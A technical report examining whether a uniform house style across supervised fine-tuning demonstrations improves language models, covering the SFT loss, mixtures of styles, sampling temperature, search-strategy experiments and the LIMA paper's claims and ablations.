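# Whether a uniform style across demonstrations improves supervised fine-tuning

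## What demonstrations, style and uniformity mean

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of training in which a language model learns to answer users by imitating demonstrations, each of which is a prompt paired with a response. A developer can make all the demonstrations follow a house style, meaning one prescribed manner of writing (tone, layout, openings, length), or can let each response take the shape that suits its prompt. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) argue in *SCAR* that more consistent responses produce a better model, provided the datasets are of similar quality. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), who wrote some of the demonstrations for *LIMA* in a uniform style, called the work laborious, so it matters whether uniformity improves the model enough to justify the effort.

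### How supervised fine-tuning works

Before SFT, a model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text rather than responding to a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note about calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, produces two sentences about Bush and his terms in office, then stops. SFT is normally the first part of that further training.

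SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining and changes the data. At each position in a response, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss takes the probability of the token that the writer actually used and adds its negative logarithm to a running total:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Developers usually mask the prompt so that its tokens add nothing to the loss, and the model therefore learns to write replies rather than users' questions. Every token of the response has the same weight in the sum, whether it is a bullet marker,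 a "Certainly" or the number that answers the question, which is why the model picks up the style of a demonstration along with its content.

A reinforcement learning (RL) stage usually follows SFT. The model writes its own attempts at a prompt, a program or a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes SFT as maximising the log-probability of the responses in the dataset, and RL as starting from the fine-tuned model and maximising the expected score of the model's own responses. Running SFT first helps because a model that cannot yet produce a well-formed attempt scores about zero every time. RL then has nothing to reinforce, as Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why*.

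Recent pipelines mostly keep to this order. *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with SFT, followed by seven more stages that begin with RL on reasoning and end with RL from human feedback. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), SFT establishes "response modes" and the gains in capability come from RL. *Limite 1B* (2026) instead interleaves short SFT stages with RL runs.

People do not write all the demonstrations. *Rufus-Air* uses 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the responses often came from older checkpoints, which are saved earlier versions of the developers' own model. A model that writes demonstrations is called a teacher, and the model that trains on them is its student. Two teachers may write quite differently, so the question of house style applies to them too.

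### Form and approach

"Style" has no single agreed meaning. Lambert uses it for the manner of an answer, such as blunt or warm, and uses "format" for its structure, such as headings and lists. Li and colleagues use "style" much more broadly, to include which solution an answer gives. This report therefore uses two separate terms. Linguistic form is how a response is worded and laid out, and approach is the solution, idea or line of reasoning it uses.

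Suppose a user wants to know how to tell whether an egg is still fresh, and three writers answer:

- Answer A: "Good question. Lower the egg into a bowl of cold water. If it sinks and lies on its side, it is fresh. If it floats, throw it away."
- Answer B: "Sinks in cold water: fresh. Floats: bin it."
- Answer C: "Good question. Crack the egg onto a flat plate. If the yolk stands up and the white holds together, it is fresh. If both run flat, throw it away."

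A and B recommend the same test but share almost none of their wording. A and C recommend different tests, though their phrasing is nearly identical, including the opening pleasantry. A house style could easily require the pleasantry and the pair of "If" sentences, but it would not normally specify whether to float the egg or crack it.

Li and colleagues call the approach side "instructional surprisal", meaning how surprising the content of a response is, given the prompt. For example, when asked for a sorting algorithm, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reliably offers merge sort or quick sort, while human answers range from those to unusual ones like StoogeSort. They also produced pairs like A and B by having a chat model rewrite human answers while keeping the meaning. Asked why FIFA opposes instant replay, a human answered that uncertainty is part of the game, football is global,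 and play seldom stops. The rewrite makes the same points in smooth prose. When the same model answered without seeing the human's text, it wrote equally smooth prose but gave partly different reasons, including the rule changes that replay would require.

Form and approach overlap somewhat. Lambert argues that style is intertwined with the information it conveys. For example, a rule that every answer must use numbered steps favours solutions that have steps. Still, a house style prescribes mostly form, and the choices it leaves open are mostly about approach.

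### Uniformity and how to measure it

Uniformity is how little the responses in a dataset differ from each other in a given feature. It is a property of the dataset, not of any single response. A dataset can be uniform in one feature and varied in another. For example, its responses may all have the same layout but follow different lines of reasoning.

We can measure uniformity by computing the standard deviation of a numerical feature across the responses. The standard deviation is roughly how far the values typically are from their average, so a small one means a uniform set.

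For linguistic form, Li and colleagues rely mainly on the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total. They describe it as a measure of function words such as "the" and "because", but their definition counts all words. By that definition, answer A has 24 distinct words out of 28 (86 percent), answer C has 24 out of 29 (83 percent), and answer B, which repeats no words, has 100 percent. A and C have similar ratios and B's is higher, as should be the case for a measure of form.

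For approach they use perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative log-likelihood per token. For a response of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of a response's average SFT loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token probability 1. A perplexity of 4 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was one in four. An unusual solution tends to have high perplexity because it contains words to which the model gave low probability.

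Odd wording also raises perplexity, so perplexity is only a proxy for approach. Li and colleagues checked how good a proxy it is with a regression on the LIMA data. Features of meaning had an average weight of 1.193 in predicting perplexity, against 0.236 for features of form. A further check attributed 4 percent of the variance in perplexity to function words and 284 percent to content words, but the second figure can't be a share in the ordinary sense. The check also counted every adjective and adverb as a content word, although these carry much of a writer's tone. Perplexity probably responds more to approach than to form, but it is hard to tell from these numbers how much more.

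Here are five invented responses, each to a different prompt:

| Response | Total words | Distinct words | Type-token ratio (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 35 | 70 | 3 |
| 2 | 50 | 34 | 68 | 2 |
| 3 | 50 | 36 | 72 | 3 |
| 4 | 50 | 35 | 70 | 9 |
| 5 | 100 | 45 | 45 | 3 |

The type-token ratios average 65. Their distances from that average are 5, 3, 7, 5 and −20, and the squares of those distances add up to 508. Dividing by five gives 101.6, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 10.1 percentage points. Without response 5 it would be 1.4, so that response accounts for nearly all the variation in form. The perplexities average 4, and their squared distances from that average add up to 32, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5. Without response 4 it would be 0.4, so that response accounts for nearly all the variation in approach.

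However, Response 5 may have a low ratio only because it is long. Longer texts repeat words like "the" and "and" more often, so the ratio falls as a text grows. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues add a measure of word variety that depends less on length. They also measure readability, sentence length, punctuation and layout.

A more serious limit for anyone who manages writers is that they can't tell from these figures why a response stands out. The standard deviation is 10.1 whether the fifth response is longer because its prompt requested a detailed plan or because of who wrote it. If the prompt was much like the other four, the writer is probably the reason.

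### What uniformity is easily confused with

Demonstrations can be uniform without being good, although careful projects often aim for both. Li and colleagues compared human answers to a set of coding questions with answers by Llama 2 13B Chat, a fairly weak model. The model's answers were far more uniform in form, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points in type-token ratio, against 24.2 for the human answers. But they were much worse when GPT-4 rated a sample of 100 from each set, scoring 1.85 for helpfulness and 1.70 for correctness, compared with 3.29 and 3.70 for the human answers.

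Length can also be confused with uniformity. A set in which every response has 400 words is as uniform in length as one in which every response has 40, but switching from one to the other would change the trained model's answers a great deal. House styles usually prescribe a length, so a comparison between a house style and free writing can easily change both the average length and how much length varies.

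Familiarity is the hardest property to separate from uniformity. It is how close a response is to what the model being trained would already write, and researchers usually measure it by low perplexity. Uniformity of approach is the spread of perplexity across a dataset. The level and spread of perplexity tend to fall together, because perplexity can't go below 1 and a dataset close to that minimum can't vary much. On the LIMA prompts, Li and colleagues reported a mean perplexity of 4.42 and a standard deviation of 1.53 for human responses, compared with 2.51 and 0.64 for responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from scratch. Llama 3 8B supplied these perplexities and was also the student in that part of the study, so the more uniform dataset was also the more familiar one, and a better result from it could be due to either property.

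A dataset can be varied and familiar, too. On the coding questions, after the researchers had filtered the prompts to keep the human answers and their rewrites close in perplexity, human answers had a mean perplexity of 1.85 and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.78, which is almost the same. Yet the human answers varied about three times as much in type-token ratio. (Llama 3 8B again did the measuring, though the student for code was a different model, CodeLlama 7B, so this is familiarity to a near relative.)

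Uniform style is a property of the responses, so it is compatible with varied prompts. Zhou and colleagues collected diverse prompts and stylistically aligned responses for the same dataset. A developer can include demonstrations of poetry, tax questions and debugging with or without a house style.

### Two ways to instruct writers

How uniform demonstrations are in form depends heavily on what their writers are told to do. Checklist guidance lists features that every response must have. A short checklist might ask writers to acknowledge the question, use full sentences, give any steps in order and stay under 200 words. A reviewer can check each item without knowing the subject. Zhou and colleagues used something close to a one-line checklist when they aimed for a uniform tone and began many of their answers by acknowledging the question.

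Judgment-based guidance states the aim and leaves the writer to decide what form serves the reader. It might read, "Write what a well-informed person would most usefully say to this user, at whatever length that takes." Under the checklist above, answers A and C to the egg question pass, and B fails on two counts. Under judgment-based guidance, B is acceptable and may be the best of the three for someone standing in a kitchen. Checking answers against this guidance requires a reviewer who can tell whether the writer judged well.

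Judgment-based guidance lets form vary, which raises the question of whether this makes the trained model worse. Without the checklist, form varies with the prompt (a quick question gets a quick answer) and with the writer (one likes bullet points, another never uses them). Approach may change much less, because the checklist mostly left it open anyway. This limits what a developer can infer from Li and colleagues' claim, which covers uniformity of both form and approach. If much of the benefit comes from uniform approach, a rule about openings and layout will not produce that part of it.

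Lambert's rule of thumb is that a model can recover from some noise in its SFT data when more training follows. He is writing about noise in general and does not test variation in style, but his rule is a reason to test models after RL as well as before it. A model that "suffers" might get more answers wrong, or it might get them right but switch unpredictably between paragraphs and bullet points, which is a different problem.

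## What the training objective does with mixed styles

When one writer answers in paragraphs and another in bullet points, the SFT loss is lowest if the model uses each style as often as the writers did and keeps to one style within an answer whenever they did. The loss therefore doesn't push the model to blend the two styles or to switch back and forth within an answer. How close a trained model comes to matching the writers depends on its size, the number of demonstrations and which prompts each style appears with.

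### Splitting the loss into entropy and divergence

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a writer, picked at random from the team, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives it. With enough demonstrations, the average loss on that prompt approaches

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y q \log q$ splits this into two parts:

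$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the demonstrations}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}}_{\text{divergence of the model from them}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the writers are, even to someone who knows their habits perfectly. It doesn't contain $p$, so training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model is from the writers. It is never negative, and is zero only when the model gives every response the same probability as the writers. Minimising the loss therefore means matching the writers' distribution, which *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) describes as a well-known property of this kind of loss.

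Suppose a team writes 70 percent of its responses in style A and 30 percent in style B, and ignore everything about a response except its style. The loss, in nats (the unit that comes with natural logarithms), is then:

| Demonstrations | Model's probability of A | Entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.50 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
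| 70% A, 30% B | 0.90 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 |

Mixed demonstrations raise the lowest possible loss from 0 to 0.611, but a model that reaches 0.611 on them has learned its data as completely as a model that reaches 0 on uniform data.

A training step on a response in style A pushes the model's probability $p$ of using A up in proportion to $1-p$, and a step on a response in style B pushes it down in proportion to $p$. If 70% of the demonstrations use A and the rest use B, these pushes balance on average when $0.7(1-p) = 0.3p$, which gives $p = 0.7$. This equilibrium is stable, but individual steps still move $p$ around it, so learning a mixture is noisier than learning one style.

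Li, Song and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one behind *SCAR*) make this argument in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* for models trained on several methods of reasoning. They separate the question of whether a model can represent a mixture from whether it learns one. The first is settled mathematically for a sufficiently expressive model, but only experiments can show whether a model of limited size learns the mixture from limited data.

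Training loss will usually be higher on mixed demonstrations, and a developer can easily misread the difference because they can't tell how much of the loss is entropy. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about pretraining: one can't tell from the loss on a word how much of it a better model could remove, at least not without asking humans what they would have written. To find out whether mixed styles have hurt a model, the developer has to look at its answers.

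### How an answer settles into one style

The loss discourages the model from switching styles within an answer, because the model predicts each token from all the text before it, and that text usually reveals the style. A model that did switch within each answer could be unpleasant to use, even if it matched the 70/30 split across all its answers.

Call the styles $z = 1, \dots, K$. Let $\pi_z(x)$ be the share of style $z$ among responses to prompt $x$, and $p_z$ the distribution of responses in that style. The ideal prediction for the next token is an average over styles:

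$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{z} w_z \; p_z(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$w_z = \frac{\pi_z(x)\; p_z(y_{<t} \mid x)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j(x)\; p_j(y_{<t} \mid x)}$$

Before the first token, the weight of a style is just its share. After that, a style gains weight whenever the text so far is likelier under that style than under the others. Suppose that an answer from the 70/30 mixture opens without a greeting, that its first sentence is a fragment, and that a bullet point follows. Say each of these features is four times likelier in style B than in style A:

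| Features of B so far | Odds of B to A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 : 7 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 12 : 7 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 48 : 7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 192 : 7 | 0.96 |

After three features, the prediction is almost entirely that of style B, and the model writes the rest of the answer in that style. If the first feature had instead been four times as likely under A as under B, the weight of B would have dropped from 0.30 to about 0.10. Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the features are independent within each style. If writers who use fragments nearly always use bullet points too, a bullet point after a fragment adds little evidence, and the weight of B rises more slowly.

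The formula describes the distribution that a perfectly trained model would match. It does not imply that the network computes these weights internally, as Li, Song and colleagues point out. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same picture, treating a pretrained model as inferring a hidden concept from its prompt to explain how it can learn a task from a few examples.

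### One choice per answer, or one per sentence

A mixture's entropy is the average entropy of the styles in it plus, at most, the entropy of the choice between them. For a 70/30 choice this extra amount is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) = 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

If the writer chooses a style once per response and the response has 400 tokens, the extra loss averages 0.0015 nats per token. An even mix of ten styles would add at most $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats per response, or 0.006 per token. *SCAR* reports an average perplexity of 4.42 for human answers to the LIMA prompts, and a response with that perplexity has a loss of 1.49 nats per token.

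A token with 0.61 nats of uncertainty is not unusual either. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of a model's predictions in step-by-step reasoning and found that about half of all tokens had less than 0.01 nats, while a fifth had more than 0.672. A token that settles the style of a whole answer would fall just short of that top fifth, and an answer of 400 tokens already contains dozens of similarly uncertain tokens.

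Mixing styles has a large effect on answers if the style changes within responses. Suppose the 400 tokens form 20 sentences, and each sentence is in style A with probability 0.7 regardless of the sentences before it. The extra entropy is now 20 × 0.61 = 12.2 nats, or 0.031 per token, which is still a small part of the loss. But earlier sentences carry no information about the style of the next one, so the probability of style B returns to 0.30 at every sentence break. A model that matched its demonstrations perfectly would mix styles as they do, and fewer than one answer in a thousand would stay in a single style throughout.

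For a team without a house style, consistency within each response therefore matters far more for training than consistency between responses. Writers who each choose a form that suits the prompt, and stick to it, produce the kind of mixture that adds 0.61 nats to the loss. A response that one person drafts and two others partly rewrite may be closer to the patchwork.

### What sampling temperature does to the mix

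The proportions so far apply when the developer samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Most systems let the developer adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and lower values shift probability towards the likelier tokens.

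If a single token decides the style, then at $T = 0.5$ the 70/30 mix becomes

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

or about 84/16. At $T = 0.25$ it is about 97/3, and as $T$ approaches zero style B disappears. *Transcendence* (2024) likens low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the experts whose behaviour the model has learned. So a developer with mixed demonstrations can get fairly uniform answers just by lowering the temperature. Lower temperatures also reduce slips later in the answer: once B has a weight of 0.96, a word that belongs only to A has a probability of at most 0.04, and at $T = 0.5$ a 0.04 chance in a two-way choice falls to about 0.002.

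Low-temperature sampling favours the most probable tokens, which don't always belong to the most common style. Suppose that responses in style A begin with any of seven different words, each with probability 0.1, while responses in style B always begin with "Sure", with probability 0.3. Sampling at $T = 0.5$ weights each word by the square of its probability, so the seven words get a combined weight of 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 and "Sure" gets 0.09. Style B then opens 56 percent of answers, though it made up 30 percent of the demonstrations. Low temperature therefore favours styles with stock openings, and a house style that prescribes an opening would have this advantage over freer writing in the same dataset.

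### Where the argument weakens

All of this assumes unlimited demonstrations and a model that can fit them. If 20 writers split 1,000 demonstrations evenly, the model has only 50 examples of each writer's style from which to learn how often that style occurs and which of its features go together. Pretraining probably helps a great deal, since the model was already trained on many bullet lists and plain paragraphs. It would help less with an idiosyncratic house style that appears nowhere else.

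Small models may also fail to learn a rare style. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) argues that a model with limited capacity minimizes its loss by allocating that capacity where each unit reduces the loss most. In experiments that mixed a small amount of knowledge-dense text into web text, models learned almost nothing from the knowledge-dense text until the model's size or that text's share of the mix passed a threshold. The paper studied how models learn facts in pretraining, and a preference for bullet points surely takes less capacity than a set of facts. Still, a small model might not learn a style that makes up only 2 percent of the demonstrations.

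Styles that begin alike take longer to tell apart. Three features that were each four times as likely under B were enough to raise B's weight from 0.30 to 0.96. If each were only 1.2 times as likely, it would take 23. Until then the model should give weight to both styles, which is not harmful in itself, but it has to detect and combine many weak clues correctly. Real models sometimes fail at much easier versions of this task, such as continuing in the language of the answer so far. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) examined 15 answers to Chinese prompts by Cohere's Command R model and found stray English in five. The switches typically came where many next tokens had similar probabilities.

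Lowering the temperature would help with switches of that kind, but not with all switches. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on prompts chosen to trigger the problem. When a token in a different language was among the candidates, it was the most likely one 56.74 percent of the time. In those cases, always taking the most likely token would still have switched languages. Both studies show that a model may fail to keep to one form even when the text so far makes that form obvious, but neither controlled the training data, so they can't show that mixed demonstrations cause switching.

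The remaining weakness, which is more likely to affect an ordinary writing project, is that the share $\pi_z(x)$ can vary with the prompt's topic by chance when there are few demonstrations per topic. If a topic has five demonstrations and each has a 70 percent chance of being in style A, all five will be in style A 17 percent of the time. Assigning topics to writers by expertise makes this much worse, because one person may then write every tax answer, and the model could learn that tax questions call for that person's habits. This is what a developer wants if the form suits the topic, but otherwise users will notice an odd change in style when they change the subject.

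When training data links form to topic, a model can also get content wrong if the form changes. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each domain of facts had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94 percent of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40 percent in a pattern from another domain. The patterns were in the prompts rather than the responses, and each was tied completely to its domain by design, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about house styles. Their recommendation still applies, which is to vary sentence structure within each domain to break the link. Using the same style across all topics would also break it. The risk comes from giving each topic its own style, which a team can do unintentionally.

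### A test with two search strategies

Li, Song and colleagues tested the theory on puzzles about converting resources. Each puzzle gives a starting inventory, a goal and a list of rules, such as one that turns one A and one B into one D. The task is to find a sequence of rules that reaches the goal. Breadth-first search examines all the inventories one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one line of moves as far as it goes, then backs up. A program wrote out both searches for every puzzle in a compact symbolic language, so the demonstrations had no errors.

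The researchers trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on the same 20,000 puzzles. One copy was trained only on breadth-first traces and another only on depth-first traces. The third was trained on both for every puzzle, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which strategy would follow. The fourth was trained on the same mixture, but a label in the prompt named the strategy. Training used about 600 million tokens per copy, counting repeated passes. The researchers counted an answer to a test puzzle as correct only if both the search and the final plan were valid.

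| Demonstrations | Accuracy on 1,000 puzzles (%) | Puzzles solved both ways in 8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first only | 98.8 | 0 |
| Depth-first only | 97.7 | 0 |
| Mixed | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Mixed, with labels | 98.5 | 94.5 |

Mixing styles had not reduced accuracy by the end of training, and adding labels, one practical remedy for mixed data, did not improve it. The mixed model solved only four more puzzles than the breadth-first model, and each condition had a single training run, so the two are best treated as equal.

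Scores this close to 100 percent could hide a difference in how fast the models learned. The results on the harder half of the test puzzles are more informative, and the last column, which averages the two single-strategy models, gives a fair benchmark for a model that uses each strategy half the time:

| Training tokens (millions) | Breadth-first only (%) | Depth-first only (%) | Mixed (%) | Average of the single-strategy models (%) |
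|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.4 | 66.6 | 33.0 | 41.0 |
| 200 | 71.6 | 86.6 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| 300 | 83.4 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 88.4 |
| 400 | 88.4 | 93.8 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| 500 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| 600 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 |

At 100 million tokens, the mixed model scored 8 points below the average of the two single-strategy models, which looks like a real early disadvantage. At 200 million it matched their average, and from then on it stayed close to that average or above it. At 200 million tokens, the mixed model had seen only about 100 million tokens of each strategy. If it had learned them separately, its score should have been around the 41.0 percent that the single-strategy models averaged at 100 million, but it scored 79.8. Most of what it learned from one strategy, such as how to apply a rule and track an inventory, evidently helped with the other. At least as much learning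 should transfer between paragraphs and bullet points that convey the same kind of content.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of four sizes on 40,000 mixed traces. After five passes, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 percent, while the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 98.0 to 99.0 percent. The researchers didn't train a 0.6-billion-parameter model on one strategy alone, so it's unclear whether the mixture lowered its score or it is just worse at the puzzles.

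The paper also counted answers that switched strategy partway through, the failure a developer with mixed styles would worry about most. Across the four model sizes, 43 of 4,000 answers switched after one pass over the data, and only one of the 43 was correct. After five passes, only one answer switched, and it came from the smallest model. Most of the remaining errors were bookkeeping errors, in which the models treated an inventory they had already visited as new, or a new one as already visited.

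Earlier results mostly agree. They come from Countdown, a similar puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) reports that a model trained on many search strategies did not rely mainly on any one of them. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a model trained on 32 strategies came close to the best result its demonstrations allowed.

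Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown, with 97,000 depth-first and 65,000 breadth-first solutions. When they sampled repeatedly on the same test problem, a model often used one strategy almost every time. Training on equal numbers of each reduced the imbalance, but it remained extreme on many problems.

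The design of the training data may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues had about one solution per problem and kept it only if the search had succeeded. Because the two strategies succeed on different problems, the problem helps predict which strategy its demonstration uses. $\pi_z(x)$ therefore varies by problem, and a model that favors one strategy on a given problem is at least partly matching its data. Equal totals for the two strategies don't remove this link. The resource puzzles had no such link, because every puzzle came with both traces.

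Even so, the 94.5 percent figure doesn't prove that the model in the resource puzzles was balanced. A model that always succeeds and picks each strategy half the time would use both within eight attempts on 99.2 percent of puzzles. One that favors one strategy 70/30 on every puzzle would still use both on 94.2 percent. Both experiments are therefore compatible with some preference for one strategy on individual puzzles. Such a preference is a drawback for a developer who wants variety but harmless for one who wants predictable answers.

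Search strategy in a symbolic language is only a proxy for prose style. The two searches diverge at one early step, after which the text so far rules out the other strategy. Prose styles overlap for longer, and Li, Song and colleagues warn that natural language has shared openings, noisy wording and legitimate changes of direction midway. Their data also had only two strategies, each with thousands of flawless examples, while a writing team has many people with less consistent habits and far fewer responses from each. A program judged the answers only as right or wrong, so it did not penalize an answer for being laid out differently from the one before, though a person reading several in a row might mind.

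Breadth-first and depth-first traces use the same keywords and layout and differ in search order, so the experiment varied the approach but not the linguistic form. It is good evidence that mixed approaches don't necessarily confuse a model, but a team that drops its house style mostly varies form, which the experiment didn't test.

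## What LIMA claimed and what its ablations tested

The belief that demonstrations should share one style comes largely from LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues described in 2023. They wrote that a consistent format generally improved the model, but published no numbers for this. None of their ablations (experiments that change part of a method to see its effect) varied uniformity alone. The LIMA dataset was also less uniform than its description suggests.

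### The superficial alignment hypothesis

LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means training a pretrained model to be a useful assistant. The paper's central idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. If so, a small number of demonstrations should be enough for alignment. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations, with the ordinary SFT loss and no RL stage.

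If SFT mainly selects a format, the demonstrations could still show more than one, since a "subdistribution of formats" can contain several. The hypothesis also implies that learning a format takes little training, in which case learning two should also take fairly little.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 65 percent of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58 percent with Google's Bard, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers and rated 25 excellent, 19 adequate and 6 failures.

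That was a strong result in early 2023 for a model with so few demonstrations. It is weak evidence about uniformity, though, because the researchers did not train a second model on the same content in mixed styles. The closest they came was training a copy of LLaMA 65B on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 demonstrations. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA to this model. A language model generated Alpaca's responses, so they were probably more uniform in style than LIMA's, which were mostly written by people. But the two datasets also differed in quality, length and prompts, any of which could explain the result.

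### How uniform the 1,000 demonstrations were

Zhou and colleagues described the responses as "stylistically aligned with each other", but they took different steps for each source:

| Source | Demonstrations | Average response (tokens) | Share of all response tokens (%) | Main steps taken for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer sites) | 400 | 527 | 30.7 | Automatic filters |
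| wikiHow (how-to articles) | 200 | 1,811 | 52.9 | New opening phrase, some sections cut |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts (stories and poems) | 150 | 274 | 6.0 | Selection by hand |
| Natural Instructions (language tasks) | 50 | 92 | 0.7 | Light edits to some responses |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 | 9.7 | Uniform tone from the start |

The 200 answers that the researchers wrote came closest to a house style, with a uniform tone and frequent opening acknowledgments. For Stack Exchange, the researchers removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They also removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening "This article..." with "The following answer...".

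The responses still varied widely after these steps. The average wikiHow response is about 20 times as long as the average one from Natural Instructions. One Stack Exchange response explains the difference between a minimum and an infimum without an introduction, in plain paragraphs full of formulas. A wikiHow article on being a lazy college student has numbered parts with bulleted advice. One response written by the researchers has a single introductory line followed by an email inviting friends to a book club.

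The SFT loss is computed per token, and the 200 answers written in a uniform tone supplied only about a tenth of LIMA's training tokens. The wikiHow articles supplied about half, or slightly less because the researchers cut texts off at 2,048 tokens. The filters mostly removed things that would sound odd from an assistant, such as "as mentioned above" or a personal anecdote. "Stylistically aligned" therefore meant roughly that a helpful assistant could have written any of the responses, which is a much looser standard than requiring particular openings and layouts.

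### The claim about a consistent format

Zhou and colleagues make the direct claim in a single sentence about the answers they wrote themselves, reporting that in preliminary experiments "this consistent format generally improves model performance". They do not give the size of the improvement, the model, the number of demonstrations or the grading method. "Generally" suggests that there were exceptions, but they don't describe any.

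It is also unclear whether consistency or the format itself was responsible. LIMA hypothesizes that the format helps the model form a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning written out before the answer), much like adding "let's think step-by-step" to a prompt. This mechanism operates within one answer, where a sentence that restates the problem gives the model something to build on. It would work just as well if half of the other demonstrations opened differently.

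Three datasets with the same content would separate the two explanations. In one, every response acknowledges the question first; in another, every response starts with the answer; and the last is an even mixture. Suppose that models trained on the two uniform sets score 4.2 and 3.8. If only the opening matters, the mixture should score about 4.0. A score well below that would be evidence that uniformity helps. Zhou and colleagues do not report such a comparison. (The authors of *SCAR* later reused LIMA's prompts with rewritten answers to vary consistency deliberately.)

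There is some evidence that the opening of an answer affects what follows. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the output layer of Llama 2, a pretrained model, to imitate Llama 2 Chat, the version Meta trained as an assistant. The output layer turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 3.7 to 14.0 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the chat model. The pretrained and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and the new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there.

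One of their examples gives prices per dozen for three kinds of pastry and asks for the total cost of several dozen of each. The pretrained model started with a "Solution" heading and simply added the three prices. With the new output layer, it started with "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by the number of dozens, but got the final addition wrong. The new layer could change any token, so the different opening wasn't necessarily what led the model to a better method. Still, the example fits the guess about chains of thought. If that guess is right, the benefit comes from a particular opening, and a model that already reasons at length before it replies would probably gain less from it.

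### The ablations

For the ablations, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model, LLaMA 7B, on various datasets. They used at least 2,000 demonstrations because training was less stable with 1,000. They sampled five answers to each test prompt and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade them for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

| Comparison | Result | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange | Filtered 0.5 points higher | Votes, length, use of the first person, references to other answers |
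| Filtered Stack Exchange and wikiHow | Stack Exchange significantly higher | Variety of prompts, source, length, layout |
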